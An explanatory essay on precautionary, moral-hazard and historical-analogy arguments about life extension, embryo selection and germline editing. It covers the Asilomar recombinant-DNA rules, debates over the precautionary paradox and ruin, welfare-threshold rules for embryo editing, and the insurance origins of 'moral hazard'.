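# Precaution, Moral Hazard and Historical Analogy in Arguments over Life Extension, Genetic Engineering and Other New Technologies

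## Which technologies are said to harm society in the long run, and by what arguments?

Critics oppose radical life extension, the genetic selection of embryos and the editing of heritable DNA largely for their expected effects on society. Some of these technologies are already on sale and some are still hypothetical. Critics often grant, at least for the sake of argument, that patients will do very well, but they predict that the same people will keep political power indefinitely, that a hereditary upper class will form, or that the public will stop caring about the causes of its problems once it can buy a remedy. To support these forecasts, they argue that uncertainty about a grave harm is itself a reason to hold back, that a technical remedy makes people neglect better solutions, and that the twentieth century's abuses of science show where this kind of work leads.

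### The technologies

Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing so that people live far longer than anyone does now. Writers differ on how much longer. *Life Extension and Overpopulation* treats a life expectancy of 120 years as moderate and keeps "radical" for a complete halt to ageing, which would let people live about 1,000 years on average before dying of other causes. In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, the philosopher Michael Blake (2025) considers a doubling from 80 years to 160. Neither is possible yet. The nearest thing to a longevity pill is rapamycin, which raised the median lifespan of mice by 23% in males and 26% in females, as Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) report in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*. Human trials have not yet shown that it slows ageing in people, according to Aging's *Rapamycin Shows Limited Evidence for Longevity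 Benefits in Healthy Adults*.

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and transfers one or two of the resulting embryos to the womb. Before the transfer, clinics can test the embryos and set aside those with a single-gene disorder such as Tay-Sachs disease. Polygenic embryo selection, a newer practice, ranks embryos by scores that add up many small genetic effects, so it can be used for conditions like heart disease and traits like height, which no single gene controls. At least two companies, Nucleus and Herasight, offer embryo testing for intelligence, according to an opinion piece in Live Science (2026), though geneticists have criticised Nucleus's predictions of such traits as inaccurate. Selection does not change DNA, so parents can choose only among chance combinations of their own genes and, apart from rare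 new mutations, cannot get a variant that neither of them carries.

The effect of gene editing on society depends on which cells it changes. The US National Academies' report *Human Genome Editing* (2017) explains that edits to somatic cells, which make up the body's tissues, stay with the patient because these cells contribute nothing to the next generation. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so later generations can inherit the change.

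Researchers have now edited one gene, PCSK9, in both adults and embryos. The protein it encodes limits how much LDL cholesterol, the kind linked to heart disease, the liver can clear from the blood. *Imperial patients among first in world to receive pioneering gene-editing treatment* (Coleman) describes a trial in which 35 adults with inherited high cholesterol or early heart disease received a single infusion that altered one DNA letter of PCSK9 in the liver. The highest dose cut their LDL cholesterol by an average of 62%. The edit is permanent but ends with the patient's death. At Columbia University, Dieter Egli's group altered the same gene in fertilised eggs and two-cell embryos, for research and without producing any babies, as The New York Times (2026) reported. Had one of those embryos become a child, the change could have reached any organ, including the ovaries or testes, and been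 passed to the child's own children. The edit missed some cells, so the child would have had a mixture of altered and unaltered tissue. The liver infusion raises the ordinary questions about an expensive drug, such as who gets it and who pays. The long-run objections apply much more strongly to the embryo edit, because only that edit can build up in a family line.

### Harm to the user, to other people and to society

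Some participants in rapamycin studies reported increased anxiety. Medicine has a good method for finding such harms to users, which is to compare a group given the drug with a group not given it.

A technology can immediately harm people who don't use it. If clinics routinely screen out embryos with a certain condition, others may think less of people who live with it. BioNews' *PGT-P why using polygenic risk scores to select embryos is bad science* warns of this kind of discrimination and stigma.

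Long-run societal harm is harm to institutions, social relations or later generations. Blake argues, for example, that life extension could weaken liberal democracy, which depends on citizens who will sometimes accept less than they could get because other people's interests matter to them. He treats this willingness as a skill that people must keep in practice, and he thinks the rough similarity of human lives helps sustain it. Rich and poor both turn 30 and 50, and they share some sense of what that means. If the rich could expect to live 160 years and the poor 80, a fiftieth birthday would no longer mean the same thing to both. The wealthy already tend somewhat to blame poverty on the defects of poor people, and Blake expects that they would then find it even easier to see the poor as a different sort of creature. He offers the argument as a reason for care and says it does not settle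 whether to condemn life extension.

The harm in Blake's story is to the relation between groups, and nobody suffers a side effect. The better the treatment works, the wider the gap between the groups and the greater the harm, so showing that the treatment has no side effects would not answer his argument.

Germline editing does not fit neatly into these divisions. The parents choose the edit but the child carries it, so bodily injury to the child belongs with harm to the user. An error that passes to the grandchildren is both a bodily injury and a harm to later generations. Critics who speak of "irreversible" damage from editing sometimes mean such errors and sometimes mean a change in society, and the two claims need largely different evidence.

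### Three arguments about one pill

A hypothetical daily pill slows ageing by half. Trials have found it safe for its users, and it is expensive for its first decades.

Critics who make the precautionary argument against life extension point out that nobody has lived in a society where many people reach 150, and that some of the possible results are grave, such as a ruling generation that never leaves office. These results might also be hard to undo, since no government will find it easy to take a life-extending pill away from people who depend on it to stay alive. The critics conclude that society should hold back before there is proof of harm. Sarah Chan, of the Institute for Science Ethics and Innovation in Manchester, sets out a mild version of the argument in a set of lecture slides. In this version, lives of 150 years and more would bring social changes with unknown consequences, such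 as two or more careers in a lifetime or a very long retirement. She answers that longer lives have already changed society and that change is not necessarily bad. Her answer works against critics who say only that the consequences are unknown, but less well against those who can describe a particular disaster and a plausible way it could happen, because the precautionary argument requires only that a grave harm be possible, not likely.

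A moral-hazard argument is a prediction that people will take less care against a risk when they are protected from its consequences. The term comes from insurance. People who take a life-extending pill might smoke more and walk less, and a city whose residents take it might put off cleaning its air. (Strictly, the smoker shows what psychologists call risk compensation and the city shows mitigation deterrence, the weakening of one remedy because another is available, but most debates use "moral hazard" for both.) The political theorist Colin Farrelly (2025), in *The Geroscience Perspective on One Health*, cites a study of 51 American metropolitan areas in which cleaner air accounted for as much as 15% of the rise in life expectancy over about two decades, so putting off cleaner air could shorten lives. But Farrelly wants both the drugs and clean air, and the moral-hazard critic has to show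 that the drugs would weaken efforts to clean the air. Even if they did, a pill that makes people somewhat careless could still leave them better off overall.

Some arguments appeal to history. In *Radical Life Extension* (2017), written for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Brian Green worries that people who place infinite value on a future without ageing will come to think it justifies any present wrong, and he says that communism and fascism showed where such reasoning leads. For an anti-ageing pill, that might mean excusing dangerous experiments on people who never agreed to them. A more familiar comparison is between embryo selection and eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) recounts the forced sterilisations in the United States and the Nazi programme that began with marriage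 bans and sterilisation and ended in mass murder. Defenders of what philosophers call liberal eugenics reply that those were coercive state programmes, while today's parents choose for themselves. Both sides accept that the past was a catastrophe, but they disagree about which feature made it wrong and whether the new practice shares that feature. The analogy holds only if it does, whatever else the two have in common.

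People often treat these arguments as the same, but evidence that refutes one often doesn't affect the others. If a long study found that people on the pill exercised as much as everyone else and that their cities went on cleaning the air, the moral-hazard argument would fail, but the fear of a permanent ruling generation and Green's concern about fanatics would be unaffected. If historians agreed that longevity research had nothing important in common with any past atrocity, it could still cause a new kind of disaster. One argument can also support another, most often when someone cites the history of eugenics as evidence that a grave harm is possible. That is legitimate, but the history is then evidence for a forecast, and the critic still has to explain how events would lead from a fertility clinic today to something like a sterilisation law.

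### Objecting to an idea, to research or to use

Opposition to a technology can also mean opposing research on it, its use, or both. British rules on embryo editing separate research from use sharply. In June 2026 the University of Cambridge announced that researchers led by Kathy Niakan had switched off a gene called NANOG in human embryos to learn what it does. They worked under a licence from the national fertility regulator, kept the embryos for at most six and a half days after fertilisation and then let them perish. Using the same technique to prevent an inherited disease in a child would be illegal in the United Kingdom. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis (2023), in *Human genome editing*, makes a similar distinction in her terminology between germline editing, which she places in the laboratory, and heritable editing. Many formal appeals for restraint have likewise targeted use. The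 National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) describes groups that called any reproductive use premature, some of which wanted a moratorium (an agreed pause) or an international ban.

He Jiankui crossed the line in 2018, when he edited embryos in China to try to make children resistant to HIV. Three children were born, by his account, and he went to prison for three years. One can consistently condemn what he did and support Niakan's work.

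Some critics object to the research itself, usually because of how they expect it to be used. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, told The New York Times that the Columbia experiments amounted to "a how-to manual" for people who want to improve babies. Štěpán Jeřábek, the study's first author, has said that the aim was to understand how embryos repair their DNA, and that many safety questions must be answered before any clinical use, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026). Both men may be right, since a finding made for one purpose can be used for others. Nucleus, which sells embryo screening and hopes such techniques will reach clinics, will support the next stage of the work.

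An objection to the idea behind a technology holds that people should not pursue its goal, or should not promote it. Green does not make this objection. He lists seven dangers of radical life extension but concludes that extending healthy life is "something of an ethical mandate". Precautionary arguments have much less force against a technology that is never developed, but the moral-hazard argument can still apply, because the idea alone can do harm. The biologist Aubrey de Grey has claimed that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably already alive. Someone who believes him may see less reason to give up smoking, which will damage their lungs whether or not the treatment ever arrives.

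### Why the harms are hard to test

The first difficulty is how long the effects take to appear. To check whether a polygenic score picked the right embryo, researchers would have to wait decades to see whether the predicted illness developed. Drugs against ageing have the same problem in humans. Mice live only a few years, so biologists can count deaths, and Austad and colleagues list 14 agents or combinations that have lengthened mouse lives in one standardised testing programme. No one can measure how fast a person is ageing at a given moment, and without such a measure a convincing human trial could take most of a career. Even then, the trial would show only whether the product works. Any effect on politics or the family would come later still, after enough people had used it for long enough.

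There is also no obvious control group. A trial can assign one person to the pill and another to a placebo, but the harm Blake describes would be small shifts in how millions of people regard each other, affecting a whole country, including everyone who never took the pill. Testing it properly would mean assigning the pill to some countries and denying it to others. Without such a test, there is only indirect evidence, such as surveys, comparisons between places that adopted earlier technologies at different speeds, and history.

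The outcome also depends on institutions that can change. Blake assumes that the therapies will arrive in a world about as unequal as this one, and there is some evidence for this, since wealthier patients already have better access to the new GLP-1 drugs for diabetes. But The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research* argues that prices would probably fall in time, and that few people would halt treatments for the over-75s merely because poor Australians are twice as likely as rich ones to die before that age. It raises a different concern, that very long lives would slow the replacement of one generation by the next and leave society stagnant. If a government gave the pill to everybody, it would close the gap that troubles Blake, but there would also be far more 150-year-olds and so more of this stagnation.

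## What does precaution ask of genetic engineering, and is it a coherent rule?

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to pause some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from very different organisms and copying it in bacteria. Nobody had been harmed, but nobody knew how likely harm was. The following February an international group of scientists met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California to decide whether to end the pause, and wrote rules for continuing the research. Some philosophers have since argued that the precautionary principle, the family of rules for acting against possible grave harm before anyone has proved it, contradicts itself. Asilomar is a useful case here because the scientists acted on unproved fears and still carried on with their research.

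### What biologists feared in 1975

Biologists feared above all that altered bacteria would escape from a laboratory and spread. A harmless strain might have acquired a gene for a toxin or genes for antibiotic resistance. DNA from mammals might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted that biologists knew little about whether laboratory strains survived outside the laboratory, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms.

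The participants agreed that most of the work should resume behind barriers matched to the estimated risk, and they did not require proof that an experiment was safe. The biological barriers were bacteria too delicate to live in nature and vectors (the viruses or small DNA molecules that carry a gene into a cell) that could grow only in particular hosts. The other barriers were physical. The participants sorted the precautions into four levels.

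| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Biologists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be slight | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the host much more dangerous or its infections untreatable | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
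| Moderate | A significant potential to cause disease or disturb ecosystems | Gloves, negative air pressure, hosts and vectors that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, incineration or filtering of exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

The conference asked researchers to put off a few experiments it considered too dangerous for any of these levels: cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. The rest of the scheme was provisional. Berg and colleagues wanted protection to be strictest at the start, and expected that experience might show many of the hazards to be smaller than people then suspected.

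They seem to have been right. The US National Institutes of Health modelled its guidelines on the Asilomar rules, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, and later relaxed them in stages. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. No epidemic or ecological disaster from this kind of laboratory work is on record. The absence of disasters under strict rules could mean that the rules worked or that there was little to prevent. Their absence after the rules were loosened is better evidence, and it suggests that most of the original fears were exaggerated. But the precautions only delayed some laboratories by seven months and required frequent showering, which seems reasonable for protection against a possible epidemic, even if it was never going to happen.

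### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle grew out of German environmental policy and had reached international treaties by the 1980s. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

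Six years later, about 35 people from North America and Europe, including lawyers, scientists and environmentalists, met at Wingspread in Wisconsin to agree on a definition, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) went further, calling for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also placed the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

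Suppose a company wants to sell an engineered beet that survives weedkiller, and a few studies suggest that the new gene could pass to wild relatives. Under the Rio wording, a government may require a strip of ordinary beet around each field. The company cannot object merely that the science is unsettled, but it can object that the strip costs too much for the protection it gives. Under the Wingspread wording, the company has to show that the beet is safe, so it loses if the studies remain inconclusive.

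Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019), in *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, base their analysis on a similar distinction. A negative precautionary principle only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, while a positive one requires precautions against certain kinds of threat. Negative principles are close to common sense, since full certainty is almost never possible, and some philosophers call them empty for that reason. Koplin and colleagues reply that these principles have had practical uses, since industries did exploit scientific doubt to delay controls on lead, asbestos and cigarette smoke. But they find little use for a negative principle in the debate over editing embryos, because hardly anyone there argues that editing should go ahead until it is proved dangerous. Nearly every official body that favours editing wants the safety questions settled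 first.

Positive principles differ widely in how bad the threatened harm must be, what precautions they prescribe and how firmly they prescribe them. At one extreme, a rule could require eliminating every threat to human welfare, whatever the sacrifice. At the other, it could advise people to consider small precautions against catastrophes that are very likely to happen, which they presumably do already. Much of the argument over whether precaution is coherent depends on which of these rules people have in mind.

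### The paradox of precaution

The best-known philosophical attack on the precautionary principle in bioethics began with a dispute about life extension. The philosopher Walter Glannon had argued that life-extending therapies might harm people in the distant future. Natural selection removes mutations that kill in childhood, because their carriers leave no descendants, but it does little about those that kill at 80. Harmful mutations therefore tend to act late in life. Glannon feared that genetic changes to the mechanisms of ageing could, over many generations, alter selection so that more of these mutations acted early, and people would fall ill and die younger. He also warned against removing genes whose benefits are easy to miss. One copy of the sickle-cell variant, for example, protects against malaria, although two copies cause a serious blood disease. He concluded only that the possibility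 of such harm should make people pause before using these therapies widely.

Harris and Holm (2002), in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, read this as an appeal to the precautionary principle and try to refute the principle itself. Their first and strongest argument is that thousands of people will go on dying of sickle-cell disease during the pause, so a rule that forbids risking grave harm also forbids the pause. They call this the paradox of precaution.

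They then argue that a harm must be serious, irreversible and beyond remedy to trigger such a rule. Irreversibility alone is not enough, because a permanent one-millimetre scar on the sole of someone's foot is trivial. Some irreversible harms can also be made good. If you block a neighbour's driveway and pay for his taxi to work, he can't get the morning back, but he has little to complain of. They see problems even with this three-part standard. If it counts serious harm to one person, it would have forbidden apple pie, because people have choked on it, and if it counts total harm across a population, it forbids childbirth.

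Harris and Holm next distinguish two ways to read the principle. As an epistemic rule, it would tell people what to believe, and in its strictest form it would require proof that an activity is harmless. Nobody can supply this proof, because proving that a crop will never cause harm would require checking every future planting, just as proving that all ravens are black would require checking every raven. A milder epistemic rule would only give extra weight to evidence of danger. If one field trial finds that a crop's pollen harms bees and an equally good trial finds that it doesn't, someone who gives the first trial three times the weight will put the chance of harm at 75%, when the evidence supports 50%. Harris and Holm argue that someone who does this in many cases will end up with many false beliefs.

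As a rule of choice, the principle would govern what people do, whatever they believe, and the objection is that it would paralyse them. Uncertainty about genetically modified plants was greatest before anyone had made one, when theory suggested possible harms and no data existed to confirm or refute it. A precautionary rule would have stopped the work at that point, so no one could have collected the data. Large field trials seem sensible before selling the seed, but the rule forbids them because they might do harm. For the same reason, it forbids the small trials that would show whether large ones are safe, and the laboratory plants that come before those. Harris and Holm call this an infinite regress of precaution.

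They allow that a moral version of the principle might hold for a very few harms so bad that no benefit could outweigh them, but they don't think most uses of the principle involve such harms. They also doubt that anyone can tell which course is the cautious one in Glannon's case. To know whether interfering with evolution is the risky course, you would have to compare the future of the human genome with and without interference. Glannon must also assume that doctors in the far future will be unable to correct the damage.

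### How well the attack succeeds

The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin replied in *A Paradox Out of Context* (2006), and Holm answered him the same year in *Reply to Sandin*. Sandin's best point, as Holm reports it, is that nobody defends a rule for distorting one's beliefs, and that the rules people do defend concern which possibilities to act on. A pregnant woman may stop taking a drug because of one worrying study without concluding that the drug is harmful. Her belief can match the evidence, and she can still stop because continuing a harmful drug would be much worse than stopping a safe one. Holm answers that a rule for acting on unlikely dangers will lead people to act wrongly just as surely as a rule for distorting beliefs leads them to believe falsely. It might, if they give up too much for protection. But acting on an unlikely danger isn't a mistake in itself, as buying fire insurance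 shows.

Sandin also denied that the principle paralyses anyone. In his view, the absurd results come from an absolutist reading and disappear once a rule specifies the threat, the evidence needed and the precaution required. Holm replied that the version he and Harris attacked already specified these things and still led to the regress. He argued that just before the first modified plant was made, scientists had identified important risks on as reasonable a basis as anyone could then have. He added that governments do adopt sweeping versions. The 1992 convention on the Baltic Sea applies the principle to damaged "amenities" as well as to hazards to health and ecosystems.

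The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 saw serious hazards and had almost no data, so by the regress argument precaution should have stopped them. Instead, they let small experiments proceed in closed laboratories, where little could go wrong, and planned to use the results to decide what to allow next. The regress argument works only if the rule's single response is to forbid. Harris and Holm's rule is of this kind, since it requires measures that "effectively prevent the possibility of harm", however unlikely the harm is. They call this a fairly weak formulation, but it is stronger than either of the texts they quote in support of it. The Wingspread participants asked only for "precautionary measures", which could be gloves or a buffer strip. The governments at Rio asked for cost-effective measures, a condition Harris and Holm leave out of their own rule. Their quotation of the Rio text also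 drops the word "full" from "full scientific certainty".

Koplin and colleagues also complain that critics have confused a modest negative principle with a demanding positive one. Holm maintains that even the Rio version is incoherent, because nobody can know that a measure is cost-effective when the science is so uncertain. This is his weakest argument, because a laboratory director can know that gloves are cheap without knowing whether a new bacterium is dangerous.

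The paradox of precaution remains even when the principle is worded less extremely, because delay also harms people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the same objection, that a principle barring every course of action with a possible grave harm will often bar all of them and so give no guidance. The obvious repair is to take only those precautions whose benefits outweigh their disadvantages, including the harms of delay. Koplin and colleagues point out that the principle then becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and picks the option with the highest total, so a separate principle is no longer needed. Anyone who wants precaution to add something has to explain why certain harms deserve more weight than their size and probability would give them.

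### Ruin

One explanation is that some losses are impossible to recover from. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve the principle for risks of ruin, meaning total and irreversible loss to a whole system, such as human extinction or the collapse of life on the planet. They oppose any action that carries such a risk unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes it. They use ordinary risk management for everything else, including large accidents that stay local.

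Taleb and colleagues start from gambling. If an action carries a probability p of ruin and people repeat it n times, the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of one in ten thousand, that chance is about 10% after 1,000 repetitions, 63% after 10,000, and over 99% after 50,000. A person who accepts each gamble because its risk is small will keep accepting them and eventually lose everything. They also treat the loss from ruin as infinite, because ruin is permanent. Any probability of an infinite loss, however small, outweighs every finite benefit, so cost-benefit analysis stops working.

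Taleb and colleagues think this rule covers genetically modified crops but not nuclear power in small amounts. A reactor accident can be terrible, but engineers have studied the risks for a long time and the damage stays in one region. Modified plants breed with wild ones and spread, and nobody can reverse this. By 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified, and much of the processed food Americans eat contains corn in some form. Taleb and colleagues also reject the comparison with traditional breeding. A farmer's bad variety dies out before it spreads far, whereas an engineered variety can cover a continent within a few years, without the generations of trial that would have exposed its faults.

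This answers the charge of paralysis well, because the principle forbids some things and permits others. A person who crosses the road risks one life, and the harm does not spread. Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccination and limited-scale use of antibiotics on the same grounds.

The formula holds only if the risk stays the same each time. If the first trial carries a risk of one in ten thousand, and people learn enough from each trial to halve the risk of the next, the total risk never exceeds two in ten thousand. The Asilomar scheme was an attempt to learn in this way. The infinite cost creates a different problem, because refusing a technology could also lead to collapse. Suppose there is a tiny chance that a new blight will destroy the world's staple crops and that only an engineered variety could resist it. If collapse has infinite cost, refusing the technology is infinitely bad as well,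 and the calculation cannot show which choice is better. Koplin and colleagues describe the same problem with any rule confined to catastrophes. Unchecked climate change could be catastrophic, but drastic cuts in emissions could conceivably cause political instability that ends in nuclear war.

Taleb and colleagues reply that they prefer removing a threat to adding a remedy. They dismiss the argument from famine, comparing it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette. They say that hunger comes from bad economic policy, and that vitamin supplements can do what "golden rice", a variety engineered to supply a precursor of vitamin A, is meant to do. This is a good argument where simpler remedies exist, but it is an ordinary comparison of alternatives and would fail wherever the simpler remedy failed.

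Taleb and colleagues show that modified genes can spread, but the step from there to the collapse of the food system or of ecosystems rests mostly on the unpredictability of complex systems. They give little weight to a history of safe harvests, since a player who survives one round of Russian roulette has not shown the game to be safe, and they require a "very long history" before the absence of harm counts as evidence. That reasoning is fair for Russian roulette, where everyone knows the gun is loaded, but whether modified crops carry a comparable danger is the point in dispute.

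By their test, embryo editing would usually be a local risk. An error in one child's DNA could pass to a few descendants at a time, but it would not spread through the population in a season as pollen can. The risk would be closer to their idea of a systemic one if clinics made the same edit in most births in a country. As in a field planted with a single crop, a hidden fault in the edit would then show up at once in everyone who had it.

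### Rules for editing an embryo

Koplin and colleagues consider only the health effects of gene editing. They list three possible benefits. Editing could let a couple have a healthy genetic child when all their embryos would inherit a disease, it could remove harmful recessive mutations that embryo selection leaves in the family, and it could add variants that protect against common illnesses. But the editing tool might change DNA in the wrong place, an intended change might have unforeseen effects, or a variant that lowers the risk of one disease might raise the risk of another. Any of these harms might stay hidden until old age, by which time the person could have grandchildren. An inherited benefit lasts as many generations as an inherited harm, though, so the number of descendants affected does not show whether editing is worth the risk.

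They then look for positive principles that avoid both the paradox and the collapse into cost-benefit analysis. One is to correct for bias. People tend to neglect distant harms, which might make them too keen on editing, but they also fear unfamiliar risks, which might make them too hostile, and nobody knows which tendency is stronger. Another is to count the harms people cause more heavily than the benefits they fail to provide. Many people think drowning a child is worse than failing to rescue one, for example, though philosophers dispute the distinction. Parents who edit will also often have a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. If that child's life is still worth living, it is hard to say whom a bad outcome has wronged.

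The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a more promising candidate, the maximin rule, which he borrows from John Rawls. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner applies it only when the threat is plausible and serious, nobody has reliable probabilities, and people care fairly little about the gains they would give up. Without these limits the rule is far too cautious. Koplin and colleagues imagine a patient with 10 units of health out of 100, and a treatment with a 99% chance of bringing perfect health and a 1% chance of losing one unit. Maximin rejects the treatment because its worst outcome is slightly worse than the patient's current health.

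Their own proposal, the sufficientarian precautionary principle, gives special weight to keeping people above a decent level of welfare or lifting them to it. They set that level at 80 and consider an edit that gives a 99% chance of a welfare level of 100 and a 1% chance of death. Someone at 50 should accept the edit, but someone already at 95 should refuse it, even though the average result, 99, is higher than 95. On this view, He Jiankui was wrong to edit embryos against HIV, because the embryos were healthy and the children would probably have had good lives without the edit.

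The rules can disagree about a single embryo. Suppose a child will certainly have a welfare of 40 if doctors leave its DNA alone. Editing has a 95% chance of raising this to 80 and a 5% chance of going wrong and lowering it to 10. The expected welfare with editing is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 10, or 76.5, so cost-benefit analysis strongly favours it. Maximin compares the worst outcomes, which are 10 with editing and 40 without, so it favours leaving the embryo alone. If the threshold for a decent life is 50, the child can reach it only with the edit, so a rule that gives priority to lifting people above the threshold favours editing.

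If the unedited child would instead have a welfare of 60, the expected value still favours editing, by 76.5 to 60. But the threshold rule now rules out editing, because the child would already be above 50 without it, and editing would create a 5% chance of falling below that threshold. So a precautionary rule of this kind differs from cost-benefit analysis, and it does not forbid everything.

A rule that considers only the chance of passing 50 can also recommend terrible gambles. If editing the child at 40 went wrong nine times in ten, the expected value of editing would drop to 17, but the rule would still recommend it because a 10% chance of passing 50 is better than none. So the rule needs to include some ordinary weighing of gains and losses. Its advice also depends on where the threshold is set. With a threshold of 35, the child at 40 is already well enough off, and the rule advises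 against an edit that, at the original odds, would probably double the child's welfare.

In this example, if p is the chance that the edit fails, editing has an expected value of 80 − 70p, which stays above 40 until p reaches about 0.57. Doctors who knew only that the chance of failure was between 1% and 30% would lack a reliable probability, but they would still know that editing had the higher expected value. The case for Gardiner's rule is stronger when the uncertainty is wider than that.

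For whole populations, Koplin and colleagues return to something like the paradox. The philosopher Russell Powell has argued that harmful mutations are building up because modern medicine keeps alive many people whom natural selection would once have removed. Later generations could come to depend on medical care and be defenceless if an economic collapse took it away. If he is right, refusing to edit also carries a grave long-term risk. Glannon had a similar worry about selection, but used it to argue against a genetic technology, while Powell uses it to argue for one. Koplin and colleagues conclude that the risks of editing and not editing look roughly symmetrical for now, and that no plausible precautionary principle rules out editing altogether, though precaution does give a reason to prefer edits that prevent grave disease to edits for looks. Their claim of symmetry is probably too generous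 to editing, because any buildup of mutations would take many generations, leaving time to measure it and respond, whereas a clinic could make a harmful edit next year.

### Crops in law, embryos in the laboratory

European law on gene-edited crops has moved from strict towards graded precaution. In 2018 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that plants edited with new techniques fall under the 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms, which requires assessment and authorisation before release. The judges relied on the precautionary principle. They exempted older methods, such as using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, because those had a long safety record. A plant with one precise edit therefore faced more scrutiny than a plant with many random, unexamined changes. Harris and Holm would find this absurd. Taleb and colleagues could defend part of it, since they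 trust a long record more than an engineer's understanding.

Legislators have since preferred to base the rules on the kind of genetic change made. England's Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 exempts edited plants from the rules on modified organisms if traditional breeding could have produced the same result. The European Commission proposed a similar exemption in 2023 for plants with a limited number of small edits, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in December 2025. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the stricter rules. Like Asilomar, this approach matches the burden to the estimated risk. It does not answer the objection from ruin, because Taleb and colleagues worry as much about how fast and how widely people plant a variety as about how its DNA was changed.

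The Columbia group's edit to the cholesterol gene PCSK9 is a good test of these rules for embryos. Most children without such an edit would be healthy, and those who later developed high cholesterol could take drugs or, if the current trials succeed, have the liver infusion. Both maximin and the threshold rule therefore count against using the edit to make a baby. The two rules could differ for a couple in which one partner carries two copies of the gene for Huntington's disease. All of their embryos would inherit the illness, so selecting among embryos cannot help, though using a donor's egg or sperm could. If they want a child genetically related to both of them, the threshold rule would support editing once its failures were rare, while the answer under maximin would still depend on whether the worst failure was worse than the disease.

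Nobody yet knows how rare the failures would be. Koplin and colleagues expect doctors to learn much about stray edits as they use the technique in other kinds of cell. A cautious regulator could allow the liver trials and embryo research to continue while prohibiting the transfer of edited embryos to the womb, much as the Asilomar scientists allowed small cultures before large ones.

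## What is a moral-hazard argument, and when does it succeed?

Unlike precautionary critics, who fear that a technology will go wrong, critics who use a moral-hazard argument can accept that it will work. Suppose the infusion that edits the PCSK9 gene in the liver to lower cholesterol turned out to halve the risk of heart disease, with no side effects. A critic could still predict that patients would give up exercise and eat more bacon, and that governments would lose interest in what food companies sell. Whether this is a reason to oppose the infusion depends on how much less careful people would become, who would be harmed as a result, and what else could prevent the change in behavior.

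### From fire insurance to geoengineering

"Hazard" entered English as the name of a dice game, and nineteenth-century insurers built their trade on the mathematics of gambling. Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, found the earliest use of "moral hazard" in an American fire-insurance guide of 1862. British insurance offices were already trying to judge moral hazard in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, once they had too many customers to know each one's reputation (Pearson 2011, *Moral Hazard and the Assessment of Insurance Risk*).

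These insurers used "moral hazard" to mean either a person of bad character or a policy that would tempt a person of good character. In 1867 Aetna instructed its agents to consider "first the moral hazard", and to ask whether an applicant was quarrelsome, short of money or stuck with goods he couldn't sell. It also warned them never to let an owner profit from a fire. Insurers charged more for a wooden house than for a brick one, but they generally refused a man of doubtful character at any price. Baker thinks that they could have charged him more too, and that they turned him away mainly to show a suspicious public that insurance was a respectable business.

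Economists dropped the interest in character. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), Kenneth Arrow observed that insurance works best against events outside the customer's control, and that few are entirely outside it. Carelessness affects the chance of a fire, and a medical bill depends on the choice of doctor as well as on the illness. Arrow did not think this weakened the case for much wider insurance. He noted that many policies already made patients pay a share of each bill, which gave them a reason to limit their spending.

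Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that patients who use more care once they have insurance show "rational economic behavior", not "moral perfidy". If 100 people split their medical costs equally, a $200 visit costs the patient only $2, so he will go even if it is worth just $50 to him. If everyone does the same, each pays $200 for a visit worth $50. According to Penn LDI, a health-economics institute, Pauly concluded that some medical expenses should not be insured at all.

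Arrow answered that rational conduct can also be wrong. His example was Judas Iscariot, who "turned a tidy profit" (quoted in McCaffrey 2016, *The Morals of Moral Hazard*). Arrow thought that moral rules and trust stop people from exploiting insurance as far as they could. The economist James Mirrlees disagreed with both men about the damage, arguing that in many cases hidden self-interest causes no significant loss of efficiency. Predicting moral hazard therefore doesn't amount to accusing anyone of a vice, or even to showing that the result is bad.

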